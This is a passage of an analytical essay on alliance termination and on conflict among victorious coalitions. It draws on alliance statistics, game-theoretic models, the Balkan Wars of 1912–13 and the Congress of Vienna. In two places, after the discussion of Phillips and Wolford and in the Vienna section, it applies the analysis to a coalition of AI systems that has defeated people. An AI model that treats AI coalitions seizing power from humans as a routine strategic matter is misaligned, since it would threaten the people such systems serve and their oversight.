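Length is a poor measure of an alliance's reliability. In the table, alliances whose members served out the agreed term were shorter on average than alliances that a member broke. Gaubatz's finding that democracies have longer alliances therefore does not show that they keep their promises more often.

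Leeds and Savun generally accepted the members' own statements about whether an alliance was still in force. Kenya took no active part in the 1977–78 war between Ethiopia and Somalia, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so Leeds and Savun counted it as continuing. Such statistics can miss the alliances that worried Walt, in which members keep the treaty long after they stop intending to act on it.

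The category of fulfilment also makes it harder to study what happens after victory. If two allies beat their enemy and let their treaty expire on schedule, the alliance counts as fulfilled, so it is not among the 180 premature terminations. Leeds and Savun analysed fulfilment separately and found a statistically significant relationship only with changes in domestic institutions and treaty provisions for non-military cooperation, not with a fall in external threat. But with only 47 such endings, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

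### Four changes that raised the risk

The main analysis uses a competing-risks model, which estimates the risk of each type of ending separately. To study violation, for example, it follows each alliance until a member breaks the treaty, and treats alliances that end in any other way as censored. The model compares alliances of the same age, so it requires no assumption about whether the risk rises or falls with time.

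In the table below, the first column of results gives the percentages that Leeds and Savun report. The other two follow from their coefficients.

| Change | Hazard of premature termination | Hazard of violation | Hazard of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by over 10% | +88% | +154% | +30% (unclear) |
| A member's political institutions have changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (unclear) |
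| The external threat to a member has fallen by over 30% | +62% | +37% (unclear) | +67% (weak evidence) |
| A member forms a new alliance with an outside state | +226% | +119% | +520% |

"Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the clearer results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of falling threat on premature termination runs from about 14% to 132%. The intervals for changes in power and institutions overlap heavily with it, so the data do not show which of the three matters most.

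The effects multiply, so an alliance that experiences both a fall in threat and a change in a member's power has about three times the original hazard (1.62 × 1.88 = 3.05).

An enemy's collapse can count as both changes at once, because Leeds and Savun measured power with an index that gives each state a share of the world total. If an enemy with 20% of the total loses half its power while everyone else stays the same, a member that had 9% now has 10% of what remains. That is a rise of 11%, enough to count as a change in power. The 62% figure may therefore understate how much the fall of a great power endangers the alliance against it.

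The 226% figure probably overstates the effect of a new partner. As Leeds and Savun point out, some states look for a new ally because they already want to leave the old one.

Falling threat has a somewhat firmer association with renegotiation than with violation, which would fit the idea that allies agree to loosen their obligations once they feel safer. However, the two estimates are too imprecise to be confident that they differ, and renegotiation weakened the obligations in only 39 of the 75 cases.

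### How fragile is the result on threat?

Leeds and Savun had to build their own yearly measure of how threatened a government felt, because no archive contains one. Only 90 of the 304 treaties named a state as the threat. Past military disputes were a poor substitute, because an effective alliance prevents the disputes that would reveal the danger.

They began with the states that each member could reasonably expect to fight, meaning its neighbours and the world's major powers. They removed any state that was allied with the member or whose foreign policy was more similar to the member's than a fixed cut-off, then added up the power of the rest. If the total for either member was more than 30% below its level in the year the alliance began, they recorded a decrease in threat.

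Suppose a country has two hostile neighbours, with 4% and 6% of world power, and also faces a hostile great power with 15%. Its threat total is 25. If the great power declines to 5%, the total drops to 15, a fall of 40%, which counts. If it declines only to 9%, the total drops to 19, a fall of 24%, which does not. If the great power keeps its strength but moves its foreign policy past the cut-off, the total drops to 10, a fall of 60%.

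The measure thus captures changes in both power and apparent intentions, as Walt's theory requires. But it does not track the threat from a common enemy. If one ally becomes much safer while the other remains in as much danger as before, the alliance still counts as less threatened.

It also overlaps with another item in the table, because a member's old enemy drops out of the threat total once the two become allies. A single treaty can therefore count as both a new outside alliance and a fall in threat.

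A larger concern is the 30% threshold. Leeds and Savun tried thresholds from 10% to 50%. Falling threat went with a higher risk of premature termination at every threshold, but the result was statistically significant only at 30%. They chose a fairly high threshold because threat totals vary so much that a low one would count most alliances as having experienced a change. Still, trying several thresholds gives several chances of finding a significant result by luck, and they describe their measure of threat as approximate and probably very noisy. By contrast, their conclusion about changes in power was the same at every threshold they tried, from 5% to 30%.

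The abstract of the published article, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), lists a change in power, a change in domestic institutions and a new outside alliance as examples of what makes a member more likely to break an alliance. Falling threat is not on the list, but the list is only of examples, so the omission does not mean that the effect disappeared. The omission is also consistent with the working paper, where falling threat had no clear association with violation. Still, the 62% figure is better treated as a provisional result from an earlier draft than as an established effect.

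Statistical support for the general claim that allies drift apart when they feel safer is therefore weaker than one might expect, given how often scholars repeat it. The end of alliances is more reliably associated with changes in the allies' own power and politics.

### Members and terms that make violation less likely

Some alliances survive changes that break others. In Leeds and Savun's working paper, each democratic member lowered the hazard of violation by 55%, and alliances between a major and a minor power had a 59% lower hazard than other alliances. The second result agrees with Morrow's, although he studied how long alliances last rather than whether members break them.

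The hazard of violation was 62% lower if the treaty also covered other subjects, such as trade, borders or minority rights. This would make sense if a government that broke its military promises also risked losing the treaty's other benefits. The published abstract again lists democracy and links to other issues as factors that reduce violation.

Formal ratification made no clear difference to violation. It was associated with a 60% lower hazard of renegotiation, though the evidence for this is weak. Treaties with a fixed term had a 168% higher hazard of renegotiation, perhaps because their members expected conditions to change and left themselves a way to adjust.

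Leeds and Savun predicted that members would be less likely to break an alliance that required close military coordination in peacetime, because doing so would lose them a valuable organisation. Instead, each step up a three-level scale of such coordination roughly doubled the hazard of violation.

They could not fully explain this, but suggested that demanding treaties may fail early, before the members have carried them out. For example, Syria and Libya agreed in 1980 to integrate their armed forces completely, and the alliance soon collapsed in disputes over how to do it. A collapse like this would be a failure to build institutions, so it would not show that working institutions weaken alliances.

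Leeds and Savun based their scale on treaty texts, which can be a poor guide to what an alliance later becomes, as NATO shows. Their result is therefore not a direct test of Wallander's theory.

Governments also choose treaty terms with their partners in mind. Friendly countries may be more willing to combine defence with trade, while countries that distrust each other may insist on close military coordination. In either case, the relationship rather than the treaty could explain the difference in violations. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two effects.

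### The alliances left out

The sample contains only alliances between two states, because members of larger alliances can leave at different times, which makes it difficult to give the alliance a single end date. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it excludes NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which are central to the debate on persistence.

A two-member alliance ends when either member leaves. In a larger alliance, the remaining members can carry on, replace the departing state or unite against it, so a member that wants to leave has to consider which of these they will do. The models of self-enforcing coalitions need at least three members, so they cannot be tested with Leeds and Savun's numbers, which cover two-member alliances.

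The figures therefore apply best to a pair of allies with an ordinary treaty. Two-thirds of the alliances in the sample had no explicit provisions for peacetime military coordination. Applying the 62% figure to a large alliance with its own headquarters would be a mistake.

### Later work on promises and peace between allies

Researchers have since looked more closely at domestic politics. In two-state alliances between 1919 and 2001, non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance early when a new leader with different domestic supporters took power. Such changes had no effect in democracies. An autocracy can therefore become a less reliable ally even if its formal institutions stay the same.

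In *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, a dissertation on why allies revise their obligations, Chen (2016) says that renegotiation has received less attention than violation. Chen argues that changes in members' external and domestic security environments cause the dissatisfaction that leads to revision. Leeds and Savun found renegotiation harder to predict, which makes sense if some allies renegotiate to do more for each other and others to do less.

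The end of an alliance is also different from a war between its members. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007) measured how long every pair of allied states from 1815 to 2001 stayed at peace. Using pairs allowed them to include members of larger alliances.

They found that peace lasted longer if allies had promised not to attack each other, agreed to settle disputes peacefully or built close military ties. In Leeds and Savun's sample, allies with close military ties violated their treaties more often, but the two results are compatible because allies can break a treaty without fighting. Military ties may lead allies to argue about their obligations while also showing each how strong the other is, which removes one of the reasons for war that Fearon identified.

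Permanent organisations, by contrast, were associated with shorter periods of peace, even when their purpose was to arbitrate disputes. Perhaps states that expect to quarrel are more likely to set up such organisations. Long and colleagues checked whether the kinds of states that form alliances could explain their results, and the basic findings held, but that check does not address why only some allies create a permanent organisation.

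Earlier studies disagree on whether allies fight each other more often than other states do. As Long and colleagues recount, Bueno de Mesquita found in 1981 that they did, whereas Ray found in 1990 that the rates were similar. The question is hard to settle partly because some governments form alliances to restrain a rival. Austria and Italy, for example, joined Germany in the Triple Alliance partly to avoid fighting each other. If partners were already close to war when they allied, a later war between them is weak evidence of the effect of losing a common enemy.

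Ronald Krebs argued in 1999 that by making its members safe from outsiders, an alliance can free them to pursue disputes with each other, using forces that the alliance has strengthened. On this view, these disputes may begin before the enemy falls, once the members no longer fear it.

### How often victors fight each other

Phillips and Wolford counted 26 war-winning coalitions, and former partners later fought each other in 12 of them (46%). If the 26 were a random sample of such coalitions, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 65%.

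China and the United States, allies in 1945, fought each other in Korea from 1950, after a revolution had changed China's government. That conflict alone would place the 1945 coalition among those whose victors later fought each other.

The 46% figure also lacks a comparison with similar states that were never partners. States that win a war together are often neighbours or major powers, and most conflicts involve one or the other, so some of them might have fought just as often without the partnership. The figure shows that winning together does not guarantee peace, but it does not show that victory caused the later wars.

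Phillips and Wolford were more interested in why some of these coalitions stayed at peace. Wolford had already written about peace after coalition victories in *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017). Their joint article combines a game-theoretic model with a statistical test. The model starts from the commitment problem between a rising victor and a declining one. It adds a defeated state that wants to overturn the postwar settlement, but the victors can deter it if they stay together.

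This invented example is simpler than their model but shows how the defeated state can matter. Two patient victors, A and B, hold spoils that yield 1 unit a year. B has a 70% chance of winning a war against A now but only a 20% chance from next year. A war would destroy a fifth of the spoils. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, A could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from a later war and will accept no less, which leaves B with at most 0.36, so B attacks now.

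If a war between A and B would give the defeated state a chance to retake everything, fighting is less attractive to B today and to A later, so A will settle for less in peace.

| Chance that the defeated state retakes everything if A and B fight | B's expected gain from attacking now | The most B can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.36 | B attacks |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.42 | B attacks |
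| 25% | 0.42 | 0.52 | Peace is possible |

In this example, the defeated state can keep the peace between the victors once its chance of recovery exceeds one in six. It can do this without attacking anyone, as long as both victors believe it would take advantage of a war between them.

In the statistical test of war between former coalition partners, shifts in power between the partners raised the probability of war, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. Phillips and Wolford conclude that a common enemy can preserve peace between victors who would otherwise fight. This possibility also matters for a coalition of AI systems if the people it defeated could recover.

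This claim is more precise than the old rule that alliances end with the threat. If the balance between the victors is stable, the loser's weakness need not lead to war between them. A beaten enemy that remains dangerous enough can still hold a coalition together.

The evidence comes from few coalitions, however, and members of the same coalition share much of their history, so pairs of victors provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would. Victors also have some control over how strong the loser remains. If victors who trust each other are more willing to leave the loser strong, trust could explain both the loser's strength and the lasting peace between the victors. Phillips and Wolford have made their data available, so other researchers can check how far the result depends on particular coalitions or ways of measuring power.

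### Power or political differences?

Davis used case studies instead of statistics and found that victors rarely fall out. Where allies had disputes, he traced the decisions behind them to see whether the cause was fear of a partner's power or of its larger share of the spoils. He concluded that balance-of-power theory explains little and that allies who fall out usually do so over incompatible political aims.

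His best evidence comes from the end of the Second World War. Britain sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, although Waltz's theory predicts that it would join the weaker of the two. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt agreed to large Soviet gains in the Far East in return for help against Japan. Later that year, Secretary of State James Byrnes was willing to let Moscow set limits on the foreign and defence policies of Eastern Europe if it allowed free elections, open trade and access for journalists. American leaders were therefore prepared to accept large Soviet gains, and objected more to how the Soviet Union ruled what it had gained.

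This is a serious problem for a theory based only on power, but less so for Walt's version, which also considers distance and intentions. Davis also doubts that a democratic Soviet Union would have ended up in a Cold War with the West. That is a reasonable guess, but no historical evidence can confirm it, and it leaves open whether Soviet power made the ideological dispute more dangerous.

The longest-lasting coalitions in his cases built most of their joint institutions after they had won, so those institutions may have been a result of good relations between the victors. NATO is unusual because it had its institutions before the Soviet collapse.

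Davis found that break-up was rarely immediate and could take years or even decades. He rejects the defence that the balance of power works with a delay, because its supporters have not explained what causes the delay. But his own results also depend on timing. He found no falling-out in the Crimean coalition, whose members remained on workable terms for a while, although France and Austria were at war by 1859.

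Some of his cases fit Phillips and Wolford's pattern, though he was not testing it. After 1864, Denmark was too weak to restrain Austria and Prussia, which were at war with each other within two years. Russia largely withdrew from European affairs after the Crimean War, and two of the victors soon fought. In 1815, by contrast, the victors left France strong enough to worry them. Davis says Tsar Alexander I favoured this partly because the remaining French danger would keep Austria and Prussia from pursuing independent policies in central Europe.

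The coalition that won the First World War is harder to fit. Davis concentrated on Britain and France, which did not turn on each other. But Italy and Japan were also victors in 1918, and by the end of 1941 both were at war with Britain, with a rearmed Germany as their main ally. A defeated state that regains its strength can frighten some victors into staying together, but it can also give dissatisfied ones an ally against the rest.

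## The Balkan League, 1912–1913

In October 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and within weeks they had taken nearly all its land in Europe. By the following July, the other three were fighting Bulgaria. Treaties, telegrams and parliamentary debates document this change almost week by week. Many of them appear in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Report of the International Commission to Inquire into the Causes and Conduct* (1914), the work of eight investigators from six countries. The report draws heavily on Bulgarian telegrams and cabinet discussions, so it covers decisions in Sofia in more detail than those in Belgrade or Athens.

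### Two treaties

The main prize was Macedonia, an Ottoman region to which Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece had overlapping claims. Those claims had obstructed an alliance for twenty years. In 1904, Serbia and Bulgaria gave up a plan for an offensive alliance after three days of argument about frontiers. Talks in 1910 failed for the same reason.

Italy's attack on the Ottoman Empire in September 1911 led Bulgaria and Serbia to resume negotiations. Anatoly Nekludov, the Russian envoy in Sofia, recalled in *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917* that the two sides spent four months negotiating the frontier and showed "such an entire lack of any conciliatory spirit" that he still wondered how they had agreed.

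Serbia and Bulgaria signed a secret treaty on 13 March 1912. Under its appendix, translated in Pollitecon's *Treaty Of Friendship And Alliance*, the allies would hold conquered land jointly and divide it within three months of peace. Serbia would get everything north and west of the Šar mountains, and Bulgaria everything east of the Rhodope mountains and the Struma river. The land between would become a self-governing province if both thought that possible. If not, a line running south-west to Lake Ohrid would divide it, and Serbia promised to claim nothing beyond that line.

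Bulgaria would accept the line only if the Tsar of Russia approved it. He could instead choose a different frontier within the strip between the line and the Šar mountains, which became known as the contested zone. Emerson Kent's *Map of the Balkan 1912* shows the line leaving Skopje and Kumanovo to Serbia and giving Veles, Bitola and Ohrid to Bulgaria. The Carnegie Endowment's investigators read the treaty as letting the Tsar move the frontier only in Bulgaria's favour. Serbia could therefore lose territory in the arbitration but not gain any, which helps explain why it later wanted him to consider a wider area.

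Bulgaria's treaty with Greece, signed on 29 May 1912, did not divide any territory. The Greeks had offered to discuss frontiers, but the Bulgarians thought little of the Greek army and wanted Salonica (now Thessaloniki), the region's main port, for themselves. They left the matter to be decided in the war, the investigators wrote, "with a secret intention of being the first to reach the desired spot".

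### Why they allied despite the coming quarrel

The allies knew that they disagreed about the spoils. Dymarski (2014) argues that the war soon showed that Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece each meant to take as much of Macedonia as possible, regardless of their treaties.

The members of the Balkan League joined forces because none of them could expect to gain much alone. Greece had fought the Ottomans without allies in 1897 and lost. Bulgaria needed the Greek navy to stop the Ottomans from shipping troops across the Aegean. Bulgaria promised Serbia 200,000 men if Austria-Hungary attacked it. Even after they allied, most of Europe expected the Ottomans to win.

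Waiting had also become riskier. After a revolt in the summer of 1912, the Ottoman government promised the Albanians self-rule over an area that included much of what the allies hoped to divide. The concession was a sign of Ottoman weakness, but if it took effect, the allies might lose the chance to divide Macedonia.

Each ally could also hope to do well in the later dispute, though not all of their hopes could be met. Bulgaria had the largest army and expected Russia to uphold its treaty rights. Serbia expected to gain an Adriatic coast, and Greece wanted a chance to reach Salonica first.

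According to the argument from foresight, states that expect to fall out after a victory should refuse to ally if the quarrel would harm them more than the victory would benefit them. The Balkan states behaved as the argument predicts for two decades, when disputes over frontiers repeatedly wrecked their negotiations. They stopped doing so once Ottoman territory seemed within reach and staying out looked worse than joining. It is unclear whether they foresaw a war among themselves within a year. The Serbian-Bulgarian treaty was to run until the end of 1920 and referred every dispute about its meaning to Russia, so Serbia and Bulgaria may have expected a bitter argument that an arbitrator could settle.

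### Victory in the wrong places

Montenegro opened the war on 8 October 1912, and the Ottomans declared war on the other allies on 17 October. The main fighting was in Thrace, the region west of Constantinople. Bulgarian armies won there at Kirk Kilisse and then at Lule Burgas, the largest battle in Europe between the Franco-German War and the First World War (Hall, *Balkan Wars 1912-1913*, 2014). The Ottomans rallied at Chataldzha, the last defensive line before their capital.

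These victories kept Bulgaria's soldiers away from the land it wanted most. In their military convention, Serbia and Bulgaria had each promised to send at least 100,000 men to the Vardar valley in Macedonia, unless they agreed otherwise. Less than three weeks before the Ottomans declared war, the two countries' general staffs agreed that Bulgaria would leave only one division on that front. Serbian and Greek troops therefore occupied most of Macedonia, and the Greeks took Salonica.

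Bulgaria might have tried to end the war in November, but it fought on for Edirne, then called Adrianople, which fell in March 1913 after Serbia sent two divisions and siege guns to help. Meanwhile, the Serbian and Greek authorities were making their occupation permanent. They closed Bulgarian schools, drove out priests and pressed villagers to declare themselves Serbs or Greeks. On 12 March, Serbian officers told the people of Veles that their town would remain Serbian, although the treaty gave it to Bulgaria.

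The table compares what the allies had promised each other with who held some of the main towns and who finally kept them.

| Town | Agreement in 1912 | Holder in spring 1913 | Holder at the end of 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skopje | Serbia, unless the Tsar ruled otherwise | Serbia | Serbia |
| Veles | Bulgaria | Serbia | Serbia |
| Bitola | Bulgaria | Serbia | Serbia |
| Ohrid | Bulgaria | Serbia | Serbia |
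| Salonica | None | Greece | Greece |
| Edirne | Bulgaria | Bulgaria | Ottoman Empire |

In the Treaty of London of 30 May 1913, the Ottomans gave up their European land west of a line between Enos on the Aegean and Midia on the Black Sea. The treaty left the allies to divide most of it themselves. But the great powers had decided to create an independent Albania, which deprived Serbia of the coast it had hoped to gain.

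### How the bargain came apart

Serbia wanted part of Bulgaria's share of Macedonia as compensation. On 25 May its prime minister, Nikola Pašić, formally asked Bulgaria to revise the treaty. He argued that Serbia had lost the Adriatic while Bulgaria had gained Thrace, and that Serbia had helped at Edirne but had not received the troops Bulgaria promised for the Vardar.

Serbia's argument about troops was weak, because the convention allowed the general staffs to redistribute them. Serbia replied that those later arrangements had been forced on it. Losing the coast to Albania was a more serious grievance, but it made Serbia less willing to give up land it already wanted. Serbia had demanded Prilep and Ohrid, both on Bulgaria's side of the line, in a secret circular in September 1912, before the fighting started.

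Serbia and Greece had not agreed on their shared frontier before the war, but they settled it fairly easily because each held land that Bulgaria wanted. Their agreement, reprinted in Pollitecon's *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia*, dates from weeks before the Treaty of London. They agreed to draw frontiers mainly according to who already held the land, support each other's claims, and propose arbitration if Bulgaria objected. If Bulgaria refused and turned to force or threats, they would fight it together. A formal alliance followed around the time of the London treaty.

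Bulgaria's strength gave Serbia and Greece a further reason to combine against it. In the agreements of 1912, Bulgaria had promised 300,000 men for the war against the Ottomans, while Serbia had promised 150,000 and Greece 120,000. On those figures, Bulgaria would have badly outnumbered either of them alone, but their combined 270,000 came close to matching its force.

On 8 June the Tsar of Russia made a last attempt at arbitration, reminding both kings of their obligation to accept his ruling and warning that whoever started a war would answer for it. Both governments agreed to arbitration but disagreed about its scope. Bulgaria wanted him to rule only on the contested zone, and to do so within eight days. Pašić told his parliament that he expected a broader arbitration that would also cover the dispute between Greece and Bulgaria. One member replied that no ruling could be acceptable if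 it left Serbia without the Vardar valley.

Russia had no troops in Macedonia to make anyone leave. It could threaten to abandon Serbia to Austria-Hungary, or Bulgaria to Romania and the Ottomans. These were serious threats, but Serbia and Bulgaria each suspected that Russia, the arbitrator, favoured the other.

### Bulgaria's attack and the Ottoman return

By June the Bulgarian army could not stay mobilised much longer, because its soldiers had been away from home since the autumn and the harvest was approaching. General Mihail Savov telegraphed one of his commanders on 21 June that the army must either fight or demobilise within ten days. If it went home, he wrote, the Serbs and Greeks would keep what they held.

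The next day Stoyan Danev, the new prime minister, made a similar argument to his cabinet. He thought Serbia would probably attack even after an arbitration, and that Bulgaria would struggle to reassemble its army in the autumn. Most ministers still preferred to go to St Petersburg, and Danev agreed.

On the night of 29 June 1913, Bulgarian troops under General Savov attacked the Serbian and Greek lines. Savov seems to have intended a limited blow. He told his generals by telegram that it should lead the soldiers to see their allies as enemies, speed up Russia's decision and force concessions. He also hoped to seize land before the great powers intervened. The cabinet was astonished by the attack and made him halt it, but Serbia and Greece kept fighting. The Carnegie Endowment's investigators could not establish who was responsible. Savov said that he had obeyed an order, and according to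 an account attributed to him, it came from King Ferdinand.

Romania had stayed out of the first war but wanted a strip of land in Dobruja, on Bulgaria's north-eastern border. Its army crossed the frontier unopposed on 11 July and moved towards Sofia. The Ottomans advanced from Chataldzha on 12 July and ten days later retook Edirne, which they had signed away in London less than two months before. The Bulgarians had already left the city in a hurry.

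In the Treaty of Bucharest on 10 August, Serbia and Greece kept most of Macedonia, Bulgaria kept only a small part, and Romania got its strip of Dobruja. A separate peace in September left Edirne with the Ottomans. In October 1915, Bulgaria attacked Serbia again as an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary.

The Ottoman recovery complicates Phillips and Wolford's finding that a defeated enemy can deter the victors from fighting each other. Russia had correctly warned Bulgaria that Romania and the Ottomans would attack it if it resisted arbitration and went to war, but the war party ignored the warning. The new Ottoman land frontier touched only Bulgaria's gains, so an Ottoman revival threatened Bulgaria and helped Serbia and Greece. A defeated enemy does little to restrain victors it cannot reach, and may even encourage them to stand firm against a partner it can attack.

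### Rival explanations

Gaps in the treaties only partly explain why the allies fought each other. Serbia and Bulgaria went to war even though they had agreed on a detailed dividing line and named an arbiter, while Serbia and Greece reached a settlement with no prior agreement. The more damaging gap was the lack of a rule for what should happen if one ally gained much less than it expected or the armies ended up in different places than planned.

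Several writers blamed outside powers. *The Balkan Wars* (third edition, 1916) holds that Austria-Hungary undoubtedly incited Bulgaria against its partners. *La Bulgarie* (1916), by Balcanicus, also emphasised Austrian influence and accused Ferdinand of intrigue, but Balcanicus was the pseudonym of a Serbian statesman who first published the book in April 1915, when Serbia was at war with Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary did raise incompatible expectations, promising the Vardar plain to Serbia in earlier treaties and later appearing to promise Salonica to Bulgaria. It also had an interest in breaking up a league that Russia had encouraged. But the claims on Macedonia were much older than these manoeuvres, and the same rival powers had been present when the allies cooperated.

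Pressure at home made compromise harder. Because the partition was secret, the Bulgarian public had never accepted giving up any of Macedonia. Pašić suggested in February 1913 that the two governments revise the treaty quietly, but by late May he had to defend his demands in parliament. His Bulgarian counterpart, Ivan Gueshov, who wanted to save the alliance, resigned after Ferdinand listened with approval to opposition leaders who advised war. Macedonian activists threatened to kill Danev if he left for the arbitration. Such pressure can explain why leaders rejected deals that might have been better than war, though it was strong partly because their armies had won so much.

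Shifting power best explains the timing of the attack. Bulgaria's army was about to disperse while its rivals were fortifying their positions, so waiting would weaken its claim. This is close to the commitment problem, since neither Savov nor Danev trusted Serbia to honour a settlement once the army had gone home. The theory is less able to explain why Savov thought an attack would leave Bulgaria better off. Bulgaria's embassy in St Petersburg had warned in a letter, which a minister read to the cabinet on 24 June, that war would end in loss, that Romania would invade and that Russia would not help. A government that believed this warning would have done better to accept an unfavourable ruling.

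The Carnegie Endowment's investigators refused to look for a single culprit, and argued that if Bulgaria was going to make concessions, it should have made them in January or February. This is persuasive, because Pašić was still open to a private settlement then, and Bulgaria still had time to find allies if he asked for too much. By late June it had no settlement and no friendly neighbours, and its soldiers wanted to go home.

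## The victors over Napoleon: the Congress of Vienna and the Concert of Europe

The powers that defeated Napoleon also quarrelled over their gains, but unlike the Balkan allies they settled the quarrel without fighting. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia then avoided war with one another, and with France, for nearly forty years. They had begun trying to preserve their alliance before they had won.

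### The Treaty of Chaumont

By the end of 1813 the allies had driven Napoleon out of central Europe, but they had not decided whether to overthrow him or how to divide his empire. *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, Webster's history for the British Foreign Office, says it was then doubtful whether they would stay united. Russia, Austria and Prussia had conflicting claims, and any of them might have made a separate peace if Napoleon had offered good enough terms.

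Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, got Austria, Prussia and Russia to sign the Treaty of Chaumont in March 1814. Each power promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately, according to the text printed in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Britain also promised to pay the other three £5 million for that year's campaign.

The treaty also covered the years after victory. If France attacked one of the four, each of the others would send 60,000 men within two months. Britain could pay instead, at £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, or £1.3 million a year for a full contingent. These promises were to last twenty years from signature, and the powers would discuss an extension three years before they ran out.

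An ally that feared abandonment once the fighting stopped now had a written promise of help, but only against an attack by France. Secret articles settled some of the peace terms, including a German confederation and a larger Holland, but left out Poland and Saxony, over which the continental powers disagreed most. The four hoped to settle those claims before their planned congress in Vienna, but they made peace with France in May 1814 without doing so.

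The allies knew before they won that they would quarrel over the spoils. According to Webster, the dispute was already harming the conduct of the war. None of them left the alliance over it, probably because they all thought a surviving Napoleonic empire would be worse than a hard negotiation with each other.

### Russia's claim to Poland and Prussia's to Saxony

Tsar Alexander I of Russia held the Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon had created mostly from Polish land that Prussia and Austria had taken in the eighteenth century. Alexander wanted to make it a kingdom of Poland, with its own constitution and himself as king. This would bring Russian power far into central Europe and leave Prussia without most of its old Polish provinces. Prussia wanted Saxony, whose king had been slow to desert Napoleon. Austria did not want a stronger Prussia on its northern border, but it also worried about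 Russia.

Prussia could therefore work with either side. In January 1814 the Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, had agreed verbally with the Prussian chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, that Austria would accept Prussia's claim to Saxony if Prussia helped to stop Alexander's Polish plan. Castlereagh based his strategy on this bargain because he wanted a strong Prussia and Austria to stand together between Russia and France.

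When Castlereagh argued with him about Poland in person that autumn, Alexander hinted that the question could end only one way, since his army held the territory. On 22 October Metternich put in writing his offer to let Prussia have Saxony, on condition that the resistance to Alexander over Poland succeeded. Castlereagh then drew up a plan for Britain, Austria and Prussia to threaten Alexander that no power would recognise his Polish gains.

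The plan failed within weeks. While the three monarchs were visiting Buda, Alexander berated Metternich and Hardenberg in front of their rulers, and King Frederick William III of Prussia gave way. Hardenberg still asked for parts of the duchy for Prussia and Austria. Alexander offered only to make Thorn and Cracow free cities, and only if Prussia got Saxony. Metternich withdrew his offer. Russian troops had meanwhile handed Saxony over to Prussian occupation, and all the great powers were hurriedly preparing for war.

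### Talleyrand and the secret treaty

Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand represented the restored French monarchy at Vienna. The four victors had agreed in September to keep the main decisions to themselves, so he began by presenting himself as the defender of the smaller states. The split over Saxony gave him a better opportunity. According to King's College London's *The Congress of Vienna*, he proposed a secret treaty with Britain and Austria to win France a seat among the great powers.

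On 3 January 1815, less than nine months after Napoleon's abdication, Britain and Austria signed an alliance with defeated France against Russia and Prussia, their partners in the victory. Within days France had joined the committee that made the real decisions at the congress. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, observes that Talleyrand, the French negotiator, then stopped defending the small states.

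The treaty's members had fewer men than Russia and Prussia. In the figures Slantchev quotes for 1816, Britain had 255,000 men, Austria 220,000 and France 132,000, a total of 607,000. Russia had 800,000 and Prussia 130,000, a total of 930,000, although Russia's figure overstated how many of its men were ready to fight.

More importantly, Alexander already had what he wanted. Britain and Austria had stopped opposing him over Poland by early December, so a war would have been about Saxony, which Russia did not want for itself. Without Russian help, Prussia would have had to face the other three powers with 130,000 men. Alexander joined them in pressing Prussia to compromise.

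Prussia took about half of Saxony, the Polish province of Posen and a large territory on the Rhine. The king of Saxony kept the rest of his country, and Russia kept most of the Duchy of Warsaw. Riker's size principle implies that victors will turn on a partner when they have no one else left to take from, but Russia, the only power strong enough to gain from doing so, already had its Polish territory.

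France helped keep the peace between the victors, as a defeated enemy can in Phillips and Wolford's model, but it did so by joining one side. The same might happen in a coalition of AI systems if one of them preferred a partnership with the people it had helped defeat.

### The order of events

Napoleon escaped from exile while the congress was still sitting, but by Webster's chronology the victors had already compromised over Saxony, so his escape cannot explain that agreement.

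| Date in 1815 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Britain, Austria and France sign the secret treaty |
| 12 January | The committee of five, including France, first meets |
| January and February | The powers settle the Polish and German territories |
| 15 February | Castlereagh leaves Vienna |
| 1 March | Napoleon lands in France |
| 25 March | The four allies renew the Treaty of Chaumont |
| 9 June | The congress completes its Final Act |
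| 18 June | The allies defeat Napoleon at Waterloo |
| 20 November | The second Peace of Paris and the Quadruple Alliance |

The king of Saxony did not formally accept the loss of his land until May, but by then the great powers had long since agreed on it. Fear that France might recover is also a poor explanation, since Britain and Austria were relying on French help. Napoleon's return matters for what came afterwards, because it let the allies prove that they would act on their promises at Chaumont, which they did within four weeks.

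### From the Quadruple Alliance to the Concert

After Waterloo, the victors treated France more severely than they had the first time, but still left it a great power. France returned to its 1790 borders, owed 700 million francs and had to support an army of occupation. Prussia tried to detach Alsace-Lorraine. According to King's College London's *The Treaty of Paris*, Waterloo had put Britain and Prussia in a better position to dictate terms, but the Duke of Wellington, who had commanded Britain's army there, argued that if France lost too much territory, it would fight to regain it at the first good opportunity.

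The four powers signed the Quadruple Alliance on the same day as the peace. In The Gazette's text, each promised to supply the troops pledged at Chaumont if France attacked or threatened the occupying force. Article 6 provided for future meetings on the peace and prosperity of Europe. The encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* calls this clause "little more than a pious exhortation", and describes the Concert that grew from it as partly a state of mind in which governments accepted limits on their aims.

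In 1818 the powers met at Aix-la-Chapelle, agreed to withdraw the occupying army from France early and admitted France to their alliance. The same four powers also renewed their original, separate pact against France and told the French government in confidence that they had done so.

Revolutions in Spain and Naples in 1820 divided the victors. At the congress of Troppau, Russia, Austria and Prussia claimed a right to intervene wherever a revolution had overthrown a government and endangered the European order. Britain rejected this principle, but it regarded Italy as Austria's sphere of influence and did not object when Austria, after a congress at Laibach, sent troops to restore the king of Naples. Britain found intervention in Spain harder to accept because France would be acting there in Europe's name. The congress of Verona approved a French intervention anyway in 1822, and Britain largely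 withdrew from continental affairs.

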